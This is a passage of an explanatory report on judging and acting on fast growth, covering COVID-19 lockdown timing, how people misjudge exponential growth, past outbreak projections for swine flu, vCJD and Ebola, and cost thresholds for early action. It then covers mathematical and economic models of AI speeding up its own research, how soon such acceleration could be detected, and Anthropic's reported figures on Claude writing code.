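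Other evidence suggests that people changed their behaviour without orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare visits to American businesses on either side of county and state borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by about 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. People may have been reacting to the same news that led officials to act, so the study does not show what they would have done a week earlier.

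Sweden is the usual example of a country that relied on voluntary changes in behaviour. It limited gatherings and moved older pupils and students to remote teaching, but it kept schools for younger children open and never ordered people to stay at home. Wood found that fatal infections there began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK, so an epidemic could start to shrink without a lockdown. But by 1 July Sweden had about 520 deaths per million people, roughly five times as many as Denmark and eleven times as many as Norway, which had both closed schools and much else in mid-March. That comparison supports early restrictions, but it covers only the first wave, and Sweden's excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe.

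### The costs of restrictions

None of the counterfactual studies subtracts the harm done by the measures. The British economy shrank by about 10% in 2020, and most pupils in England were out of school for months. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that official statistics tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the response. Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, an open letter from British academics, accuses the Inquiry of bias. It notes that the Inquiry grew out of petitions by bereaved families and says that people harmed in other ways have had little chance to be heard.

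These harms are a reason to want better evidence before locking down a country, but they are not a clear argument against acting early. Some would have occurred anyway, since frightened people avoid shops and hospitals even without a lockdown. Early action may also have made the restrictions shorter. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculates that with measures one week earlier, England could have reached the same low level of cases after 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. Like the other estimates, this one is weakened by its assumption that people would have complied equally well.

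New Zealand's strictest lockdown lasted 33 days and ended with very few new cases. The government had closed the border to most foreigners shortly before the lockdown began, and it kept the border closed to most of them for about two years to keep the virus out. Many citizens abroad had to wait months for a quarantine place before they could come home.

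## How people and outbreak models misjudge growth

A minister who distrusts an epidemic model has to rely on judgement instead, and in experiments people usually underestimate growth by a wide margin. Some outbreak models have overestimated it by just as much, so anyone deciding whether to act early has to allow for both errors.

### Guessing too low

In the 1970s, the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, described as yearly measurements of pollution, and asked them to estimate a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the figure five years later would be about 22,000. Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported in 1975 that often two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and people with daily experience of growth processes did no better.

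According to Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), participants correctly applied a constant growth factor rather than simply extending a straight line, but they typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the series above, that means growth of about 22% a year instead of 172%, and an answer of around 400.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimated growth more when they saw more data points. They gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points along the same curve, and those who saw seven gave answers about a third as high as those who saw three. They favour the explanation that people look at the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink when more values cover the same stretch. If so, daily case counts might be harder to judge than weekly ones, although the students worked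 with invented numbers and had only 20 seconds per problem. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people did much better with falling series, which about a quarter of them extended correctly. Fermi's team also worked with a quantity that fell towards zero.

COVID-19 let psychologists study the same mistake in a matter people cared about. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks in late March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. Participants who estimated the case totals for the previous five days guessed too high for the first three and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

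In another of their experiments, all participants learned the current total and the doubling time and estimated the total 15 days ahead. Those who first wrote down a figure for every third day gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one step, and they supported distancing and a lockdown significantly more. Wagenaar had found that working year by year made no difference, probably because his participants had to work out the growth factor themselves, while the Americans only had to double a number five times.

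*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated this experiment with 124 German students. Those who received help gave estimates 142% higher. They also approved more of contact restrictions, but not clearly more of closed restaurants, compulsory masks or part-remote teaching. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10 to 15% of the American participants clicked at random or barely read the questions, which would have inflated the original estimates. The misjudgement is well established, but the evidence that correcting it changes political views is weaker, since only one of the four measures showed a clear effect in the replication.

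### Charts and doubling times

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, which people are good at extending. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they underestimated exponential trends less on a logarithmic scale.

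Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed 2,074 US residents a chart of COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020 and asked which of two six-day periods had added more deaths. About 84% of those with a linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with a logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also predicted too many deaths for the following week. The data may explain part of the conflict, because American deaths were no longer growing at a constant rate by mid-April, and anyone who extended the earlier straight line on the logarithmic chart would have overshot.

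The effect of chart scale on policy views is also unclear. In the study by Romano and colleagues, people who saw the linear chart were less supportive of closing businesses but wanted them to stay closed for longer. A Canadian experiment, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found no effect on support for confinement. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) also describes the results on chart scales as conflicting.

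Giving people doubling times may reduce their errors more than showing them charts. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that people misjudged growth less when they heard how long cases took to double instead of the daily percentage increase. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it, since over 80% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low and then did so themselves.

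Even people forecasting a real outbreak tend to guess too low. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) reports that people's combined forecasts for the 2022 outbreak were too low for almost every quantity until shortly before the result was known. Two to eight weeks ahead, these forecasts were still more accurate than three simple statistical models, including one that assumed the current doubling time would continue.

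### When growth slows

The correct answer in the German experiment was 1.6 million US cases by 9 April 2020, but the actual count that day was about 460,000 because growth had slowed. A student who answered correctly would therefore have overestimated the real count, and a model that holds transmission constant makes the same mistake.

*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* examines COVID-19 deaths in 20 American locations during the first wave. In at least 18 of them, models in which transmission falls as deaths rise fitted the data better than a model with constant transmission. The constant model underestimated how transmissible the virus was and overestimated how many people it would infect. If caution has already slowed the growth in deaths, fitting a constant rate to the data gives too low an R, which can understate the urgency of acting early. The model also doesn't let people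 become more careful later, so the simulated epidemic continues until few are left to infect.

People may also change their behaviour because of the projection. Officials who publish an alarming figure usually hope to prevent that outcome, so a low final count can mean a bad model or a good response. It is impossible to tell which from the count alone, so it helps to know when growth slowed, what had changed by then, and what happened in places that did not respond.

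### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, an influenza virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that people under 50 had no antibodies to it. David Sencer, then director of CDC, the US public health agency, proposed vaccinating the whole population. The decision was urgent because manufacturers had just finished making the next season's vaccine. If they slaughtered the roosters that fertilised their eggs, as they usually did, they could not resume production for several months.

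The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. Doctors then reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. The pandemic never came, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

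The vaccine cannot explain why there was no pandemic. Months before the first injection, health officials had found no swine flu in the communities around Fort Dix. The rest of the world also escaped a pandemic, although the World Health Organization had recommended a policy of "wait and see" (Dehner 2010, *WHO Knows Best?*).

It is harder to show that the warning was wrong, because officials never gave a probability. *Reflections*, the final chapter of a 1978 study that Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the health secretary, reports that Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to give one. Nearly everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not. If the chance was 10%, the most likely outcome was no pandemic, so a single year without one is very weak evidence about whether 10% was right. A fair test would need many such warnings, each with a stated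 probability.

### Variant CJD

In 1996, British scientists described variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people probably caught from the meat of cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Several hundred thousand infected cattle had already entered the food supply, and nobody knew how long symptoms took to appear after infection. The first few deaths could have been a large part of a small epidemic with a short incubation period, or the beginning of a huge one with a long incubation period. In 2000, Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and colleagues calculated that the deaths so far were consistent with a total of 63 to 136,000 cases; the United Kingdom has recorded 178 deaths.

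That total lies within the range, so the projection technically did not fail. But almost any outcome would have fallen within a range that wide, and people remember the upper end as if it had been the prediction.

Action taken in response to the projection cannot explain the low death toll, because the projection covered people who had already eaten contaminated meat, and doctors had no treatment to offer them. The government had banned the most dangerous cattle tissues from food in 1989, years before the projection. The upper figure was so high because researchers did not know the incubation period or how many people were susceptible. A few more years of data on deaths narrowed the range considerably. In 2003, Ghani and colleagues expected about 40 further deaths and at most 540, and fewer than 80 followed.

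It is still uncertain whether some vCJD infections are incubating. In 2013, a survey of stored appendices found the abnormal protein associated with the disease in about 1 in 2,000 samples, which would mean about 30,000 people in Britain carry it. Researchers later also found it in samples from people who had probably never eaten contaminated meat, so it is unclear what the protein indicates. It will take decades of further monitoring to learn whether carriers fall ill.

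### Ebola in 2014

By the end of August 2014, West African authorities had reported 3,685 Ebola cases. In the CDC report *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nobody stepped up control measures or changed their behaviour. They multiplied this by 2.5 to correct for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million.

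The two countries had recorded about 18,800 cases by 20 January, so the projection of 550,000, which was not adjusted for unreported cases, was nearly 30 times too high. The 1.4 million figure is not comparable with the outbreak's final count of about 28,600, because it estimates all cases in those two countries, while the final count covers only recorded cases but includes the whole region.

About two weeks after the last data used to fit the model, its estimates were still close, 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone. But cases did not double in those two weeks, whereas going from the 8,000 cases projected for 30 September to 550,000 in January takes about six doublings, one every 18 days. With a doubling time of 30 days, the total would have been about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues suggested limiting such projections to around three months, and this one ran for nearly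 five. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reports that WHO officials warned of 21,000 cases by November without stronger efforts. About 13,000 were recorded by then, so this shorter-range projection missed by much less.

CDC director Tom Frieden said at the time that he expected the response to prevent the worst case, and the United States had already pledged $763 million and 3,000 troops. In *Questions and Answers* (2015), CDC attributed its new, lower estimates to the treatment units, home care kits and education that had arrived since August.

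The timing only partly supports this explanation. New cases in Liberia peaked around the end of September, too early for the CDC report or most of the promised treatment units to have caused the decline. According to the *New York Times*, nine of the eleven units that American troops built there never treated an Ebola patient. Liberians had by then begun to isolate the sick and bury the dead more safely, which the model assumed they would not do. In Sierra Leone, the epidemic peaked about two months later, so the extra treatment beds had time to have an effect. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the beds prevented about 57,000 cases there, though this figure also depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence would come from comparing districts, because they received beds and burial teams at different times. A consistent fall in infections soon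 after help arrived would show that the response worked, while equally early falls in districts still without help would show that the model omitted how people react to an epidemic.

*Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* is easier to check against what happened. It projected no peak before the end of 2014, which was wrong for Liberia. It also concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic. That makes a good response a weaker excuse for the wrong projection, though the actual response also included safer burials.

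### When acting is worth its cost

The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones explained the swine flu decision to Neustadt and Fineberg with a four-cell grid: a pandemic or none, and a vaccination programme or none. He saw avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a programme. Sencer and Millar likewise prefer doing too much to doing too little if people could die, and they consider the possible waste of money a minor risk. Neither view gives much weight to the harm from a programme without a pandemic, which is what happened. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (2009) describes the choice better, as weighing a small but nearly certain harm from acting against an uncertain chance of a much larger one.

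Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the harm comes, and that it prevents a loss of L if the harm does come. If the probability of the harm is p, acting prevents a loss of pL on average. It is therefore worth its cost when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

L is only the loss that acting prevents, which can be much smaller than the total damage.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that a swine flu epidemic could cost more than $6 billion, and used a 10% probability of an epidemic in their calculations. The vaccination programme had a budget of $137 million. If the vaccine protects 70% of those who receive it and 80% of the population accepts it, the programme prevents 56% of the damage, or about $3.4 billion. Dividing $137 million by $3.4 billion shows that the programme is worth its budget if the probability of an epidemic is above 4%, so at 10% the government should vaccinate.

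Only about a fifth of the population had received the vaccine when the programme stopped. At that uptake, it would have prevented about $840 million of damage and the threshold probability would have been 16%, so a probability of 10% would not have justified the cost. Schoenbaum and colleagues, who used somewhat different costs, also found that the result depended on uptake. Vaccinating adults aged 25 and over paid for itself only if more than 59% accepted.

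This calculation leaves out the protection that vaccinated people give to others, which would lower the threshold. It also leaves out side effects, which would raise the threshold from 4% to 7% if they cost $100 million. The loss of trust after a false alarm is not included either. That loss is hard to price, but it may make people less willing to follow the next warning.

### The price and value of waiting

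The rule compares acting with never acting, but governments can often wait, look again and decide then. If the growth turns out not to be real, waiting saves the cost C. If it is real, waiting causes extra damage D, and the government still has to pay C. Assuming that the wait settles the question, it is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected damage:

(1 − p) × C > p × D

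The government should therefore act at once when p is above C / (C + D). The faster the growth, the larger D becomes and the lower this threshold falls. Suppose that acting costs 10 units and that, if the growth is real, 10 units of damage will follow even if the government acts today. Each doubling during the wait doubles that damage. For a wait of one week:

| Doubling time | Extra damage from waiting (D) | Act now if p is above |
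|---|---|---|
| 71 days | 0.7 | 93% |
| 14 days | 4.1 | 71% |
| 7 days | 10 | 50% |
| 3 days | 40 | 20% |

Meltzer and colleagues modeled how delays in expanding Ebola treatment would affect the number of new cases. If the expansion began on 23 September, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day. Starting one month later raised the peak to 4,178. With a two-month delay, new cases had reached 10,184 a day when the simulation ended on 20 January.

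The value of waiting depends on how much a government can expect to learn. The thresholds in the table apply when a week is enough to find out whether the growth is real. If the government could identify only half of the false alarms in that time, the expected saving would be halved, and the threshold at a doubling time of 7 days would fall from 50% to 33%. If it would learn nothing, waiting would have no value unless acting became cheaper in the meantime.

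A government can sometimes learn more without losing time by taking the low-risk part of a decision early and postponing the rest. *Reflections* argues that in March 1976 only vaccine production had a tight deadline. The government could have bought the vaccine and begun injections only after a second outbreak. Fineberg later described production to WNYC Studios as a kind of insurance. Sencer and his colleagues feared that the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. Sceptical state officials claimed that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months, but nobody tested this. Still, the months without a second outbreak were informative, and a stockpile would have kept much of the protection without exposing 45 million people to the risk of side effects.

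*Reflections* also recommends deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. In 1976, President Gerald Ford publicly committed to vaccination without naming any such evidence, so he had no grounds for changing course as long as advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible.

### A probability nobody has tested

Both rules need a value for p, and often nobody has a reliable one. The 10% for swine flu was an expert judgement about a rare event, with only three earlier pandemics in the century to learn from. A programme with 80% uptake would not have been worth its cost if the true value was 3%, while the uptake of one fifth would have been enough if it was 20%.

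A probability from a model may look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model puts the probability of a disaster at 40%, someone who ignores the model would put it at 2%, and the threshold for acting is 10%. Giving both views equal weight results in 21%, which is above the threshold, but giving the model a weight of one in ten results in 5.8%, which is below it. The decision then depends on how far one trusts the model. Criticality analysts can base that trust on benchmark experiments, and climate scientists can base it on past projections that can now be checked against what happened, but the weight given to an untested model is a guess.

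The problem is worst when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss L is a million times the cost C, then under the rule a government should act at any probability above one in a million, and no track record can show whether a model's estimate should have been one in a million or one in a billion. Nearly any warning would then justify nearly any measure of that cost, including measures against opposite dangers. In such cases, it matters more whether a measure would work, what harm it could do, and whether a government can reverse it after learning more.

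## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

AI research has never sped itself up without a push from outside, so any estimate of how likely this is to happen soon has to rest largely on untested models. The models describe recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help with AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems help more. The loop has a threshold, as k and R do, and progress can change very little when the loop crosses it. The time before faster progress becomes visible depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder and how long each round of the loop takes.

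### Two effects of an advance

An advance in AI has two opposite effects on the next one. The better system makes researchers more productive, but the advance has also used up one of the easier ideas. Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, compares the two effects in a ratio:

R_AI = (recursive gain × share that reaches successor systems) ÷ hardening

The recursive gain is how much an advance could raise the productivity of later research. Part of this gain is lost because some AI-written code fails its tests and some good proposals wait for computers or human review. Hardening is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves.

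Suppose that a laboratory's AI is 1% better than it would otherwise have been. Research productivity falls by 2% because the easier ideas are gone. The better AI could raise productivity by 3%, but only four-fifths of that gain, or 2.4%, reaches the successor system. R_AI is the gain divided by the loss, 2.4 ÷ 2, or 1.2. Research is now slightly faster, so the 1% lead grows. If only half of the 3% gain reached the successor, R_AI would be 0.75 and the lead would shrink. An R_AI of 1 is therefore a stability boundary, above which small leads grow and below which they fade.

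With twice the staff and computers, the laboratory might produce advances twice as fast. It would also use up the easier ideas twice as fast, so R_AI would still be 1.2. (In Fermi's pile, by contrast, every added layer raised k.) More money or computing power can therefore speed up progress without moving the loop towards its threshold. Extra computers can move it towards the threshold if they also raise the share of the gain that gets through, for example by clearing a queue of AI-proposed experiments. The speed of progress alone is thus weak evidence of whether AI research has crossed the threshold.

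### How fast a small lead grows

Near the threshold, Burtsev's model gives this approximate growth rate for a small lead:

growth rate ≈ vσ(R_AI − 1) ÷ (1 + vσ × R_AI × τ)

Here v is throughput, or how much AI improves in a year, σ is hardening, and τ is the time in years before an advance makes research more productive. With an R_AI of 1.2, a half-year loop and a vσ of 0.083 a year, the growth rate is 0.0166 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.6% a year, and the lead doubles in about 44 years. If vσ is instead 4 a year, the growth rate is 0.8 ÷ 3.4, or about 24% a year, and the lead doubles in about 3 years.

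| Throughput × hardening (vσ), per year | Doubling time, half-year loop | Doubling time, one-month loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 44 years | 42 years |
| 4 | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |
| Unlimited | 1.9 years | 4 months |

R_AI is 1.2 in every cell, so growth can look slow or dramatic at the same distance above the threshold. The last row follows the formula for the doubling time of an epidemic, T × ln 2 / ln R, with the length of the loop as the generation time T. The length of the loop hardly matters at low throughput but is the main limit at high throughput, where a laboratory has to shorten the loop to go faster.

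### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev also simulated whole trajectories, on a scale where 0 is today's AI and 1 is the most that current research methods can achieve. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. The peak values of R_AI in the table follow from his formula.

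| Scenario | Recursive gain | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the weak case, R_AI starts at 0.75, spends about five years just above 1, and falls back below 1 well before AGI. The pace of progress rises by less than 2% during those five years. It stays within about 15% of its initial level until AGI, whereas without feedback it would have dropped to a quarter of that level. An observer would see AI improving steadily and might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. The feedback mostly prevents a slowdown, but it still brings ASI forward by 71 years.

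Feedback also matters below the threshold. In the smooth scaling scenario, R_AI never gets near 1, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. The two fastest scenarios are poor examples of a quiet crossing because they start above the threshold, with R_AI at 1.5 and 3.75.

Every scenario ends below the threshold because Burtsev assumes that research gets harder and harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. A new kind of architecture or training could raise that limit and start another episode.

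The dates deserve little weight because Burtsev chose 24 years as the time to AGI without feedback to match expert surveys from 2023 and 2025, whose median dates for human-level AI or AGI were 2047 and 2050. If AGI were six years away without feedback, the other times would also shrink, but by less than a factor of four because the loop would still take half a year.

### Supercritical only together

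Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. Suppose that in a group of three similar laboratories, each advance leads to 0.6 further advances at the laboratory that made it and 0.25 at each of the other two. Each laboratory alone is well below the threshold of 1, but each advance leads to 1.1 further advances across the group, so the three together are supercritical.

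Burtsev derives the general condition from a matrix of how strongly each laboratory's advances help every other. He then compares three invented networks. In the open network, all three actors are subcritical on their own and put in 20% less effort than in his reference case, but they share a lot and take 2.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. Closed laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, even though they have a shorter loop. Competing blocs that put in 20% more effort reach AGI first, after 9 years, and then take another 4.4 years to reach ASI. These numbers depend on how Burtsev set up the networks, but the possibility of collective criticality does not. A company that measured only its own loop could correctly find it subcritical while the industry as a whole was above the threshold.

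### The same balance in economic models

Economists have long studied how research effort turns into new ideas, and several groups have adapted their equations to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard one:

growth of A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra progress comes from extra effort. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This r equals Burtsev's R_AI when none of the gain is lost and the loop takes no time.

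Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, so r is about 1.4. At that value, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The estimate of r is very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill studied three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% range includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Small differences in r above 1 also greatly change the projected pace. With an r of 1.05 and the same β, the pace would rise by only about 10% in the first year and take nearly ten years to increase tenfold.

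Chan and colleagues assume full automation from the start. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and ask when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Those inputs are now growing very fast. The world's stock of AI chips, for instance, doubles about every seven months. Like imported cases in an epidemic, these inputs can produce steep growth even when the feedback loop is subcritical, or too weak to sustain acceleration without them.

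Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to better algorithms > 1

Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to research effort, and each 1% of effort eventually makes algorithms 1.2% better. The product is 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, so the loop is above the threshold. Halving any of the three factors lowers the product to 0.6, which is below it. The third factor, the return to research, is what Chan and colleagues call r. They in effect set the product of the other two to 1.

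In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real loop is below the threshold but getting stronger. The elasticities can also fall. If AI writes code ten times faster but each idea still needs a large experiment, laboratories will run short of chips, and further improvements in AI will add less and less to research. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Limited data suggest that software alone cannot drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

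### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities might accelerate first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as coding, mathematics and making programs run faster. Broad capabilities might meanwhile improve at their old pace because they depend on data that is scarce or slow to collect. An acceleration could then be well under way inside the laboratories without being visible in economic output.

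An acceleration may also be temporary. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one, then even making that step free would only halve the total cost. Progress would then depend on the step that AI can't improve. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. While it lasts, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds, and its first months may look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

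An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides some evidence for this pattern. In it, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and better agents may get further before they stall.

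### Why the length of a round limits an explosion

In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, software quality becomes infinite on a definite date if r is above 1. With their central values, that date is about 19 months from the start. They treat this as the point where the model breaks down. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that quality becomes infinite because the equation lets every improvement feed back instantly. In reality, each round of improvement takes time, because somebody or something has to design, train and test the next system. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are.

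Growth can become infinite within a finite time only if the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, so even the same small improvement in each round would make growth infinite by then. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many of them never fit into a finite time.

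Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a fixed date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay to the equation of Chan and colleagues and proves that any delay, however short, keeps software quality finite at every date. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of software quality still eventually doubles about every six months. A hundredfold improvement would then become ten-thousandfold after six months and a hundred-million-fold after a year. The proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements feed back at once.

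Several feedback loops of different lengths already exist. Ord estimates that AI could redesign the software around a model within seconds, while improving the model's training takes months and developing a new technology for making chips takes decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of AI research, so they would probably run out of improvements if the slower ones made no progress. Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs take three months or more, but note that developers can keep improving a finished model without repeating the full run.

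Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress starts as exponential growth at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off. This result is still concerning, because even a constant tenfold speed-up with no feedback would squeeze ten years of progress into one.

### How soon an ideal observer could tell

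Li and colleagues calculated how long the quiet period would last for an observer with almost perfect information. In their model, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random, and each one multiplies the quality of AI by a fixed factor. The observer sees every idea and knows both how fast ideas arrived at the start and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. After a preset number of ideas, the observer must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central values. Its "months left" are the months until progress becomes infinite in this model, which has no delay.

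| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Pace by then (start = 1) | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% improvement | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| 10% improvement | 30 | 11.4 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold improvement | 5 | 24.9 | 89 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small steps, chance averages out and the observer can tell that progress is accelerating while most of the time is still left. If it comes in a few large jumps, a short wait between two jumps may just be luck, and by the time the observer is sure, the pace has already risen at least tenfold. The evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas, so twice as many ideas give about eight times the evidence.

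Real observers would need longer to detect the acceleration, because they see published models and test scores instead of every idea, and they don't know the starting rate or how strong the acceleration is. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough to detect it reliably. It is also unclear which row of the table is closest to reality, because nothing in the data corresponds directly to the size of an idea.

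Even if we knew that r is above 1, we could not say how long an explosion would take. Li and colleagues drew r from a distribution that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges, 0.73 to 2.09. Among the draws above 1, the median time until progress becomes infinite is 17 months, but about 15% take longer than five years and 7% longer than ten. The long waits come from values of r just above 1. In this model, ten years without a visible explosion would be unusual if r were above 1, but would not prove that r is below 1.

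### What depends on the choice of equation

None of these calculations shows that AI research is near a threshold. Burtsev states that no one has directly measured the recursive gain, how steeply research gets harder, or how the share of the gain that gets through changes as AI improves. He chose values that produce different kinds of trajectory. The scenario table therefore contains projections in the strict sense, with no indication of which is likely.

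The data behind the estimates of r have a serious flaw. Computing power grew along with research effort during the years they cover, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to better software may have come from more chips. That would make their r too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r could be too low, such as the omission of improvements made after a model's main training. They add that researchers have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

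The form of the equation matters as much as the numbers in it. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which better algorithms help only as long as training runs keep growing. Automated researchers could then keep finding better algorithms while AI capabilities stood still for lack of chips. Past data can't easily rule this out, because training runs have grown throughout. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers might find algorithms suited to small runs if they had a reason to look for them.

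More generally, Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually become infinite, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. For example, if capabilities grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, they would be growing faster than exponentially, but they would never become infinite if that pattern continued.

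The scale used to measure AI can also change what the growth looks like. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating of playing strength. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Two laboratories using different scales could therefore correctly describe the same year of progress as steady or as accelerating.

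## What AI companies and forecasters report about research speed

As of December 2026, there is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but estimates for the past year range from 10% faster to nearly three times as fast. Most of the best evidence is secret, and none of the public evidence shows that progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and staff stopped growing.

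### Counting code and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Engineers also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of work, because it had not planned to do that work.

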